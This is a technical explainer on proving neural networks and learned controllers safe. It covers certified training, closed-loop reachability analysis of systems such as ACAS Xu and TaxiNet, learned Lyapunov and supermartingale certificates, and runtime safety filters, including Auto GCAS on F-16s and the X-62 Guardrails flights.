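Developers can make verification easier by including it in training. Certified training adjusts the weights to improve both the network's usual output and the worst output that the computed bounds allow. The original gatekeeper plan needed networks of this kind.

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that, in theory, networks that can be verified with plain interval bounds can closely approximate the behaviour of other networks. However, the known construction is likely to grow exponentially with the size of the input domain, so it is not practical.

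In practice, certified training costs a good deal of accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give these figures for some of the best certified image classifiers, where certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier also proves stability:

| Dataset and permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes), 2/255 of the brightness range | 83.5% | 66.0% |
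| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Conventional networks classify more than 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but a network certified to tolerate changes of about 3 per cent in brightness classifies fewer than 60 per cent correctly, even when the images have not been altered.

Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. *Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that accuracy and robustness need not conflict under reasonable assumptions about the data. On this view, much of the loss comes from using fast verifiers that can't prove every true property. Training must then produce a network that the verifier can certify, which constrains the network more than robustness itself requires.

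The competition figures give some support to the idea that verifiers are part of the problem. At the 2/255 limit, a wider CIFAR-10 network had a higher ordinary accuracy, 85.4 per cent, but a certified accuracy of only 60.3 per cent. α,β-CROWN gave no answer within 1,000 seconds for 14 per cent of the test images. Some of those images may be provably stable, but a guarantee is of little use if it cannot be computed in time.

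Progress is also hard to measure. *Adaptive Certified Training* (2023) raises the concern that apparent advances may only reflect a different balance between accuracy and robustness. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) found that earlier comparisons used different training schedules and poorly tuned settings. When it compared the methods under equal conditions, it also found that certified models share many of their mistakes, so running several together may provide less protection than one would hope.

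### Proofs from an understanding of the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a network has learned. If they succeed, a proof could follow the algorithm's logic instead of splitting into cases for one unit after another. This would restore some of what made the car's written rule easy to verify.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of very small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list of K. A brute-force proof runs the model on every possible list, which gives the exact accuracy, but the number of lists grows exponentially with K. A proof that uses an explanation of how the model finds the maximum can cover many lists at once. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding makes proofs shorter, and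 that explanations that match the model's computation more closely give tighter bounds.

The main obstacle is what "Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" calls compounding structureless errors. An explanation of a network accounts for most of what the weights do but leaves small errors that follow no known pattern. Many of these may cancel out in normal operation, but a worst-case proof has to allow for all of them adding up in the harmful direction, which can make the bound too weak to be useful. Larger networks have more places for these errors to accumulate.

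The models in this study had a single layer and lacked several standard parts of a language model, and the task had an easily defined correct answer. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists later work on the method by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. It presents compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations, since a good explanation should lead to a short proof with a tight bound. This is a useful test for interpretability research, but it falls well short of a safety guarantee. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates of typical behaviour. Such estimates would be easier to obtain but would no longer rule out the rare failures that an attacker looks for.

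## Can a learned controller be proved safe together with the machine it controls?

The proofs by Katz and colleagues about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks each cover a single piece of advice. Whether two aircraft miss each other also depends on how far the advised aircraft turns after each piece of advice and what the network advises from the new position. The network and the aircraft form a closed loop, in which the network's advice changes the aircraft's state and the new state becomes the network's next input. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) explains that a safety proof for such a system has to include the machine's dynamics, the equations that describe how it moves.

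### A loop small enough to check by hand

Take a machine whose state is a single number x, such as a vehicle's drift from the middle of its lane. At each step a network chooses a correction u, and the next state is

x' = 1.2x + u.

Without corrections, the drift grows by 20 per cent a step. The specification is that x always stays between −1 and 1.

Suppose a verifier has shown that, for every x in this range, the network's output differs from −0.7x by at most 0.2. Then u = −0.7x + w, where w is between −0.2 and 0.2, and so

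x' = 0.5x + w, which gives |x'| ≤ 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

Every state in the range |x| ≤ 1 leads to another state in that range, so the range is an invariant and the guarantee holds indefinitely. The proof needs one bound on the network and one line of algebra about the machine.

The proof would fail with plain intervals, which would show only that u lies between −0.9 and 0.9. Since 1.2x lies between −1.2 and 1.2, x' could then be as large as 2.1. To reach that value, the network would have to push the vehicle further out when it is already at the edge, which the linear bound rules out.

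Suppose the sensor has an error e, so the network receives x + e. The next state becomes x' = 0.5x − 0.7e + w, and its size is at most 0.7 + 0.7|e|. This bound stays within 1 only if |e| is at most 3/7, or about 0.43. The network can then receive inputs of size up to 1.43, so the verifier has to prove the bound of 0.2 on that wider range, parts of which may have had no training data. The guarantee also now depends on an assumption about the sensor, which no analysis of the network or the equation can establish.

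### Following every trajectory at once

For most machines, nobody knows a suitable invariant in advance. Reachability analysis does not need one. The verifier starts with the set of all initial states, computes a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later, and repeats this for as many steps as needed. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that length of time. In the example, the range shrinks from ±1 to ±0.7, ±0.55 and ±0.475, and approaches ±0.4.

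With more state variables, the exact sets have complicated shapes, so tools enclose them in simpler ones, such as boxes. Each enclosure adds states that the system can't reach, and the next step carries them forward, which is called the wrapping effect. For example, a square that turns by 45 degrees needs an upright box of twice its area. If each turn is applied to the previous box, then after eight turns the box has 256 times the area of the original square, even though the square itself is back where it started. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes how quickly such errors compound when researchers simply connect a tool for networks to a tool for physical systems.

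A verifier can also work backwards from the unsafe states to see whether any initial state leads to them. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward analysis, although tracing a set backwards through a network is difficult.

### Collisions in the ACAS Xu loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, avoided that difficulty by rounding the aircraft's state to a grid before passing it to the network. The network then gives only one answer for each grid cell, which can be found by running it once, however large the network is. They divided the unsafe states into 1,267,200 pieces and traced each one back second by second, keeping only the earlier states in which the networks would have given the advice that led to that piece.

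The assumptions favoured the system: the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed advice instantly, and the other aircraft flew straight at constant speed. A violation meant that the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. The search usually found one in less than a minute, and the original networks, without rounding, also failed from the same starting points.

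In one case, a slow aircraft receives a turn command as soon as a faster one comes within range, about 18.5 km away, but still cannot get clear. Another case is more worrying because the system turns an aircraft back into danger when it is already moving away from the other's path. The properties Katz and colleagues proved did not prevent this.

Bak and Tran obtained a proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. At 964 feet per second they found another counterexample. The proof applies only to the version with rounding, and it checks the distance between the aircraft once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each get 2,400 feet closer between checks, while the danger zone is only 1,000 feet across. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets could extend the method to continuous time.

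They also compared their search with random simulation. In level flight, batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained about 17 violations on average. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, 150 million simulations produced only about seven, and in all of those the system's own aircraft flew at 343 feet per second or less. The case at 964 feet per second also involved vertical closing, so simulation had missed a region of failures.

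### What closed-loop tools could prove in 2026

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition, tests tools on small machines with neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes results from four tools on 12 benchmarks. The table gives some of these results, with the fastest time among the tools that kept to the benchmark's timing of decisions.

| Task | State variables | Network | Time covered | Result |
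|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 5 layers of 20 units | 5 s | Proved in 0.5 s |
| Simple car driving to a target | 4 | 1 hidden layer of 500 | 10 s | Proved in 7 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 2 hidden layers of 64 | 6 s | Proved in 135 s |
| Same robot, training for robustness | 4 | 2 hidden layers of 64 | 6 s | Proved in 2.3 s |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 12 | 3 hidden layers of 64 | 5 s | Proved in 33 s |
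| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 hidden layers of 256 | 40 s | Not settled |

No network in the competition has more than about a thousand neurons, and the set of solved problems is essentially the same as in 2025. The proofs also cover short periods and narrow ranges of starting conditions. In the cruise-control benchmark, the car's initial speed varies by only 0.2 m/s.

Frequent decisions make verification harder. In one benchmark, a neural network must balance a pole on a cart for ten seconds, making a decision every 0.02 seconds, or 500 in all. Only the tool CORA could verify the controller, and only after the range of each starting variable was cut to 40 per cent of its original size. Training a controller for robustness can make verification much faster. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the robot's controller with standard training, but 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained for robustness.

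Some results depend more on the world model than on the network. VerticalCAS is an openly available example of a system that advises pilots to climb or descend. For one starting climb rate, −22.5 feet per second, two tools proved it safe if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but found a near-collision if the pilot always chooses the worst one.

The choice of time model can also reverse a result. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) joins all the time steps into one large graph and applies linear bounds and branch and bound to the whole graph. Its tool, CLIPPER, took 79 seconds on the simple car, where two earlier tools of a similar kind took more than one hour and more than four hours, but it reached no result on the quadrotor or the spacecraft. CLIPPER works in discrete time, so it models the machine as moving in jumps. Under this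 model, a pendulum controller from the same set of benchmarks violates its specification. Three of the competition's tools proved the same controller correct for continuous motion with periodic decisions, and a fourth found a violation when the network acted continuously. A claim that the controller is verified should therefore state which model of time the proof used.

### Learning the reason for safety

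The alternative to following trajectories is to prove the system safe by finding a suitable function V of its state. A Lyapunov function is zero at the desired resting state, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves, much like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Finding one proves that the system settles. A barrier function has a level that no trajectory from a permitted start can cross, and all the unsafe states lie on the other side. In the one-variable example, |x| works as both, since it shrinks whenever it is above 0.4 and can never pass 1. Such functions give guarantees without a time limit, and errors don't accumulate because each condition concerns only one step or one instant. Engineers can also use barrier functions as safety filters during operation.

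The difficulty is finding the function V. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) trains a small neural network to serve as V. A learner fits the network to a sample of states, and a verifier then searches the entire region for a state that breaks the conditions. If the verifier finds one, the learner adds it to the sample and tries again.

One example from Abate and colleagues has two variables. The rate of change of x is −x + xy, and that of y is −y. The aim is to prove that the system settles at the origin from any starting point within a distance of 100. A natural first guess for V is x² + y², the squared distance from the origin. This guess fails because V should always be falling, but its rate of change, 2x²(y − 1) − 2y², is +192 at x = 10, y = 2. Giving y more weight, as in x² + 2500y², satisfies the conditions throughout the region. Their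 program found a valid function of this general form on its third attempt, after two counterexamples.

Nobody has to trust the learner, because the verifier checks the final function. But the loop between learner and verifier may never finish, and it quickly slows down as networks get larger. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) says that most recent work on learned barriers assumes complete knowledge of the system and uses solvers that scale poorly to deep networks.

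When wind or other disturbances make the motion random, V cannot fall at every step, but it can fall on average. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, use a function called a reach-avoid supermartingale. To prove that the system reaches its target without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least p, they require that:

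- V is never negative;
- V is at most 1 at every initial state;
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state;
- outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected value falls by at least some fixed amount at each step.

For p = 0.9, the system can't enter an unsafe state unless V first reaches 10. V starts at 1 or less, never goes below zero and falls on average, so its chance of ever reaching 10 is at most one in ten. V can't keep falling forever, so if it never reaches 10, the system reaches the target.

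Žikelić and colleagues train the policy and V together, each as a network with two hidden layers of 128 units. Their verifier checks a slightly stricter condition than the required one at the points of a grid. Because there are limits on how fast the functions can change, passing this check proves that the required condition also holds at the states in between. This works for a few variables, but the quadrotor has twelve, and a grid with 100 points per variable would need 10²⁴ points.

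They certified success probabilities of 93.3 per cent for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1 per cent for a pendulum and 90.4 per cent for a collision-avoidance task. The true probabilities may be higher, but a guarantee that allows one failure in ten is far too weak for an aircraft. They also tried to certify briefly trained policies without changing them, which failed in all three tasks. When the loop could also adjust the policy, it succeeded in two. Some of the original policies may have been unsafe, but the result still favours training a policy and its proof together over looking for a proof afterwards.

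Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, divide a long task into stages, each with its own policy and supermartingale. Five stages with a 93 per cent guarantee each give only 70 per cent for the whole task, so they also derive a tighter bound for each stage. These methods work in discrete time. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the approach to continuous time, for which earlier neural supermartingales gave no formal guarantee. ARIA funds a project at the University of Birmingham on supermartingales for temporal logic, a language for requirements about the order of events.

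### When the state comes from a camera

All these proofs assume that the controller receives the machine's true state, either exactly or with a bounded error, but many machines have to estimate their state from images. The best-studied case is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network for keeping a taxiing aircraft on the centreline, which researchers analysed as part of DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), a camera on the right wing supplies the images, the network estimates the aircraft's heading and its offset from the centreline, and a handwritten controller steers. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

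The handwritten steering rule in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) is easy to analyse. It sets the steering angle to −0.74 times the estimated offset minus 0.44 times the estimated heading error. If the heading estimate is correct, the rule holds the aircraft steady only where the estimated offset is zero. A network that always estimates the aircraft's position as 1.5 m too far to the left will therefore make it settle 1.5 m to the right of the centreline. As in the one-variable example, a safety proof needs a limit on the error e, which here comes from a neural network.

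Proving such a limit requires a description of the images the network might receive at each position. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, identify the lack of a mathematical model connecting position to image as a central obstacle. The image depends on sunlight, rain, tyre marks and dirt on the lens as well as on position and heading. A theorem covering all possible images would be false for every network. In complete darkness, for example, the camera produces the same black image everywhere on the runway, so any network's estimate must be wrong for most positions. The theorem therefore has to be restricted to images that show the runway well enough, and, as with pictures of stop signs, nobody can write a formula for that set.

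Researchers have therefore replaced the camera with something they can describe. The 2021 study on generative models used a second network, trained to draw runway images. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading and two extra numbers that account for other variation between pictures. Connecting this generator to the vision network gives a single network with four inputs, which a verifier can handle. The researchers still had to simplify the problem. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes how they reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to greyscale images of 8 by 16, from 216,000 numbers to 128, and used a smaller image generator. The resulting theorem covers every picture the generator can draw but no others, so it does not cover a wet runway if the generator cannot draw puddles.

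*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) replaces the camera and the network with a table of error rates. Researchers divide the possible positions into classes and measure, on a representative set of images, how often the network mistakes one class for another. A verifier can then calculate the probability that the aircraft reaches an unsafe state. This works for a vision network of any size, but the accuracy of the result depends on how representative the images are. The table also gives little information about errors that persist, and a shadow that causes an error in one frame will probably cause one in the next.

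A third approach, in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), leaves out the 24-layer vision network. It derives a condition, like the limit of 0.43 on the sensor error, that the network's estimates must meet for the rest of the system to be safe. Engineers can test or monitor whether the network meets this condition, but the safety proof assumes that it does.

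These assumptions can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) compared a simulated taxiing aircraft that used a vision network with one that knew its exact position. The vision network caused extra failures mainly near the edges of the runway, and the off-centre camera contributed to some of them. In one run the aircraft left the runway, but it stayed on when a runway marking was covered in the images. A proof of stability under tiny changes in brightness would not have revealed this failure.

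Vision networks are also hard to verify because of their size. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) describes a notional taxiing network with about 100 layers and more than two million parameters, far larger than any network in the closed-loop competition. Even with a faster verifier, someone would still have to specify which images the proof must cover.

### After retraining

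A closed-loop proof has a part about the machine and a part about the weights, and only the second depends on training. In the one-variable example with a perfect sensor, the part about the machine holds for any network whose output stays within 0.5 of −0.7x. The verified network was within 0.2, so a retrained version is still safe if its output has moved by no more than 0.3 for every x in the range. The new weights have to be verified to establish this, but the part about the machine can be reused.

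A learned certificate can also be partly reused after the policy is retrained. Of the four conditions on a supermartingale, only the last involves the policy, so the other three still hold. The verifier can check the old V against the new policy, and if it finds a counterexample, the learning loop can start again from there. Reachable sets are less reusable because each one depends on all the network's earlier decisions.

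Several methods reduce the work of checking the new weights:

- *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) gives conditions under which engineers can avoid a complete new verification.
- *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reuses the way the old proof divided the problem into cases, which makes the new search faster.
- *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) stores the intermediate steps of each proof and uses them to guide retraining, so that the verified properties are likely to survive. One of its examples is an ACAS Xu network.

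Even if an update to the controller is likely to pass verification, it still has to be checked. That is manageable when engineers update the controller every few months. A controller that keeps learning while it operates would have to wait for verification before using each update, or run without a valid proof until verification finishes.

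## Which physical guarantees hold whatever the policy does?

Engineers can leave the learned policy unverified and use a safety filter to check each action it proposes. The filter checks the action against a model of the machine before the action reaches the actuators, the parts that move the machine. If the action fails the check, a simple verified backup controller acts instead. Engineers then don't have to re-verify the network after each retraining or specify which camera images a proof must cover.

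### A proof that never uses the policy

In the braking-car example, the car may accelerate only while it keeps enough room to stop before the wall. Now let an arbitrary policy propose an acceleration u every t seconds, anywhere from full braking, −b, to full power, a. The filter works out the gap and speed at the end of the interval and passes the proposal on only if

d − v·t − u·t²/2 ≥ (v + u·t)²/(2b),

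which means that the car would still have room to stop. If the car would come to rest within the interval, the filter only has to check that it does so before the wall. Whenever the check fails, the backup controller brakes as hard as it can.

Suppose the car has room to stop at one decision. If the filter passes the proposal, the inequality guarantees that the car also has room at the next decision. It has room throughout the interval between them too, because the spare room, d − v²/(2b), changes at a rate of −v(1 + u/b), which is never positive. The spare room therefore can't run out and then recover. If the filter rejects the proposal, the car brakes fully, and the gap and the stopping distance shrink by equal amounts, as in the original proof. The policy affects the argument only through u, and the argument holds for every u in the range.

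The same reasoning works for any machine if engineers can find a set of permitted states, all of them safe, that the machine never leaves while the backup controller is in charge. The filter passes an action only if every outcome the model allows is still in the set. A machine that starts in the set then stays there, provided that four conditions hold in reality:

1. Complete mediation: every command that can move the machine passes through the filter.
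2. An adequate model of the dynamics: the machine does nothing that the model rules out.
3. Trustworthy state estimates: the filter's figures for position, speed and so on are right, or wrong by no more than a known amount.
4. A safe fallback: the backup controller can keep the machine safe from every permitted state.

### Switches, shields, barriers and monitors

The car's filter uses the Simplex architecture, which switches between the policy and a backup controller. As *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) describes it, the filter predicts the state one step ahead under the policy's command. If that state is permitted, the filter passes the command through unaltered. Otherwise, it substitutes the backup controller's command.

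A Simplex filter restricts the policy to states from which engineers have proved that the backup controller can recover. If that set is small, the policy has little freedom. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this by giving a mobile robot several backup controllers and working out, as conditions change, where each can guarantee recovery. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults, and it also protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitating examples.

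Another variant does not require a verified backup controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the system always holds a trajectory it has already checked and can return to at any time. It accepts a new command only if it can also check a safe continuation. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that such a design is safe even when both controllers are black boxes. In one of their case studies, neural networks flew groups of simulated F-16s and occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the aircraft provably never collided.

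Shields are filters that a program builds from a specification in temporal logic and a simplified model with finitely many states. The program first marks every state that breaks the specification. It then marks each state from which no action is sure to avoid the marked ones, and repeats this step until there are no more states to mark. During operation, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state.

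In a simple example, a car moves towards a wall along a track of squares. Its speed is the number of squares it moves per turn, and it can change its speed by one before each move. A program marks every state from which the car cannot avoid hitting the wall. It marks speed 2 with no free squares ahead, because the car hits the wall even if it slows to 1. It also marks speed 3 with two free squares, because slowing to 2 uses up both squares and leads to the state already marked, while any other choice hits the wall immediately. The program thus works out that a car at speed 3 needs three free squares, without being given a formula for stopping distance.

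Temporal logic can also express rules about sequences. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of never choosing a certain action three times in a row. This flexibility requires a finite model, and a grid with 100 values for each of six variables already has a trillion states.

Barrier-function filters alter an action as little as possible. For the car, a suitable barrier function is the spare room, m = d − v²/(2b), which must never fall below zero. The filter lets it shrink by no more than α·m per second, where α is a constant that engineers choose. The less room is left, the more slowly it may shrink, so it can approach zero but never cross it. Combining this limit with the rate of change given above produces a cap on the acceleration:

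u ≤ b(α·m/v − 1).

If the policy proposes less than the cap, the filter does nothing, and if it proposes more, the filter sends the cap itself. For a car at 20 m/s with b = 5 and an engine that can add at most 2 m/s², the cap depends on α as follows:

| Gap to the wall | Highest acceleration allowed, α = 1 per second | α = 10 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 70 m | No restriction | No restriction |
| 60 m | 0 | No restriction |
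| 50 m | −2.5 m/s² | No restriction |
| 42 m | −4.5 m/s² | 0 |
| 41 m | −4.75 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

With α = 1, the filter starts to restrict the engine at 68 m and brings in the brakes gently. With α = 10, it does not act until 42.8 m, where the original rule stopped the car from accelerating, and then it acts abruptly. Both settings are safe in the model. For a machine with several controls, the filter usually solves a small optimisation problem at every moment to find the nearest permitted action. Jäger and colleagues note that such filters can make the controls chatter (switch rapidly back and forth).

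Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer's ModelPlex method starts from a finished proof in the logic behind the tool KeYmaera. It turns the proven model into inequalities that a computer can check while the machine runs. Some test the policy's choices, as other filters do. Others compare successive measurements to check that the machine still behaves as the model allows. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites work by Fulton and Platzer that combines formal proofs of this type with reinforcement learning.

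The second kind of check can expose a bad assumption, though sometimes too late. Suppose the car begins full braking at 20.2 m/s with 40.99 m to go. If the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s², as assumed, its speed a tenth of a second later should be at most 19.7 m/s. If they deliver only 4 m/s², the speed is 19.8 m/s and the monitor raises an alarm. But by then the car needs 49 m to stop at that braking rate and has only 39 m left.

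### The F-16 and the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a safety filter that has been in regular service on US Air Force F-16s since late 2014. It supervises a human pilot, whose policy nobody can verify. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes the pilot as the black box in this arrangement. The filter, which is the white box, contains no machine learning.

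Auto GCAS is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often after blacking out in a hard turn or losing track of which way is up. Such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. According to Edwards AFB, the California base where the Air Force tested the system, the recovery begins the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity, until the aircraft is clear.

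Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, while *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force's research laboratory (AFRL), gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither page is dated. Both counts come from the system's developers and depend on judgements about what would have happened without it. In some cases, however, there is little doubt. For example, a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out in a high-speed manoeuvre, and the system had already begun the recovery when the student came round.

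Auto GCAS still falls short of the guarantee in the theorem, by design. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the system's three design principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots can switch the system off and might do so if it kept interrupting them.

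The designers therefore measured how late a recovery had to start before pilots stopped finding it a nuisance. Test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their own comfort threshold and then rated their anxiety. The "nuisance budget" is the time between that threshold and the last moment when a recovery would just clear the ground. Any error in the map, the navigation or the prediction has to fit within it. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of historical accidents. To prevent all of them, a filter would need to act earlier, and so would interrupt more flights that were in no danger.

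Neither count of saves comes with a count of needless activations, so outsiders cannot easily weigh the saves against the needless activations. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) still treats premature activation and false alarms as a problem for pilots' work and their trust in the system.

Lyons and colleagues also warn of the opposite problem, that pilots who trust the system too much might fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool. A learned policy could develop a similar habit if it trained with a filter in place and nothing discouraged it from relying on the filter. The theorem would still hold, since it covers every policy. But the machine would spend much of its time at the edge of the permitted set, where a small error in the model or the sensors can cause an accident.

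### Filters in newer experiments

Auto GCAS takes over completely when it acts. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a more gradual filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. Their filter, Guardrails, uses a level turn of 180 degrees as its backup manoeuvre. It continually simulates that turn from the aircraft's current state and finds the smallest margin, h, that the simulated aircraft would have from any limit. It then sends the controls a mixture of two commands:

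(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh).

The constant β sets how quickly control shifts to the backup manoeuvre. The backup command has a weight of 5 per cent when βh is 3, 37 per cent when βh is 1, and 100 per cent at the edge of the permitted set, where h = 0.

The theorem for this filter covers almost any policy. Commands may jump from one moment to the next, but a small change in the aircraft's state must not by itself cause a jump. ReLU networks satisfy this condition, but the version of the ACAS Xu networks that Bak and Tran analysed does not, because it rounds the aircraft's state to a grid. The car's proof needs no such condition because its filter checks separate decisions instead of a continuous stream of commands.

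The flights took place in September 2024, with a human pilot trying to break the limits. Guardrails completed all 14 test points, keeping the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and outside restricted airspace. In some tests it also had to hold the load below 4 g, which left the backup manoeuvre little margin, since a level turn banked at 75 degrees already requires 3.9 g.

The filter's commands stayed within the 4 g limit, but the measured load exceeded it by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues trace this to their model, which treats the aircraft's response to a command as a simple lag, although the real response is more complicated. The overshoots were small, and a wider margin or a better model would prevent them, but they show that an aircraft can exceed a limit in flight even when the limit holds in the model.

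Guardrails also reduced performance. It began to act relatively far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot pressed against a limit. A stronger filter would reduce the bobbing but take more control away from the pilot. In some tests, the aircraft also lost speed rapidly, which the filter did not control.

These flights did not test a learned policy, although the VISTA can fly under an AI pilot. For learned policies, the evidence comes mostly from simulations and smaller machines. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), agents with a shield performed at least as well as agents without one in every scenario, and in most cases they learned better. A shield can help learning because it keeps the agent from spending time on disastrous choices. The method's main drawback, according to the paper, is that it needs a model of which actions are unsafe.

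A filter can also be useful where verifiers of neural controllers fail, as every tool in ARCH-COMP did on spacecraft docking. The filter would need to know only how hard the thrusters can brake. If they can slow the craft at 0.05 m/s² and it approaches at 0.5 m/s, it needs 2.5 m to stop. The car's proof then carries over if it allows a small speed at contact, since docking involves touching, and adds a margin for the drift that orbital motion causes. The adapted proof would rule out a fast collision whatever the network did, but it would not show that the craft ever docks.

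*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex-style enforcement as a complement to testing and proof, especially while realistic learned systems cannot be completely verified. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most driving filters check for collisions and other local dangers, but not whether the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints within its remaining budget. These filters would therefore allow a car to avoid a collision by turning into a dead end.

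### How the conditions fail

Complete mediation requires hardware that lets the filter take control. After a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan's air force asked the Americans to speed up the installation of Auto GCAS. According to *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, these aircraft have analogue flight computers, which engineers must first convert to a hybrid digital type. Completion has slipped from 2026 to 2028. Even on aircraft with Auto GCAS, mediation is incomplete because the pilot can override the system or switch it off. Designers accept this because the filter may be wrong, but the theorem would no longer hold if a learned policy had access to the same switch.

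Errors in state estimates are harder to deal with, because the conditions that cause them in a policy can also cause them in its filter. On a dark, cloudy night in December 2020, the pilot of an F-16C became disoriented and the aircraft dived into a forest in Michigan, killing him. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) found that the aircraft had no ground-collision avoidance system. Its ground-proximity warning relied on a radar altimeter on the aircraft's underside, which was not pointing at the ground in such a steep dive, so the pilot would have received no warning. Fitting Auto GCAS might not have prevented the crash, because it needs precise navigation to locate the aircraft on its terrain map, and the aircraft had lost its GPS signal.

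Another F-16C crashed in South Korea in December 2023. The U.S. Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* reports that the combined GPS and inertial navigation system failed in bad weather, and that this failure disabled the main flight instruments. The pilot then relied on a standby instrument whose readings contradicted the others. Any filter on board would have needed a way to decide which readings were right.

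If engineers know the largest possible sensor error, they can allow for it. For example, if the car's sensor may be wrong by up to 1 m in the gap and 0.5 m/s in the speed, the filter must assume the worst case for both. At a measured speed of 20 m/s, this raises the threshold for full acceleration from 42.8 m to 45.9 m. The usual remedy for outright sensor failure is a second sensor. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if each of two redundant components fails with a probability of at most one in n, and the failures are independent, both fail with a probability of at most one in n². If n is 10,000, that is one in 100 million. But independence is a strong assumption, because two cameras in the same fog are likely to fail together, and a single fault in the F-16's combined navigation unit disabled several of its instruments at once.

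The better the fallback, the larger the permitted set can be. In the Michigan crash, investigators calculated that when the aircraft was diving at 45 degrees and 550 knots, an immediate 7 g pull would have levelled it out in about 2,000 feet. At 4 g, the most the pilot is estimated to have pulled, the same recovery needed 3,500 to 4,000 feet. The dive then steepened until the aircraft was pointing almost straight down, which increased the height needed to recover. A filter that intervenes only at the last moment therefore needs an accurate estimate of how hard its backup controller can pull.

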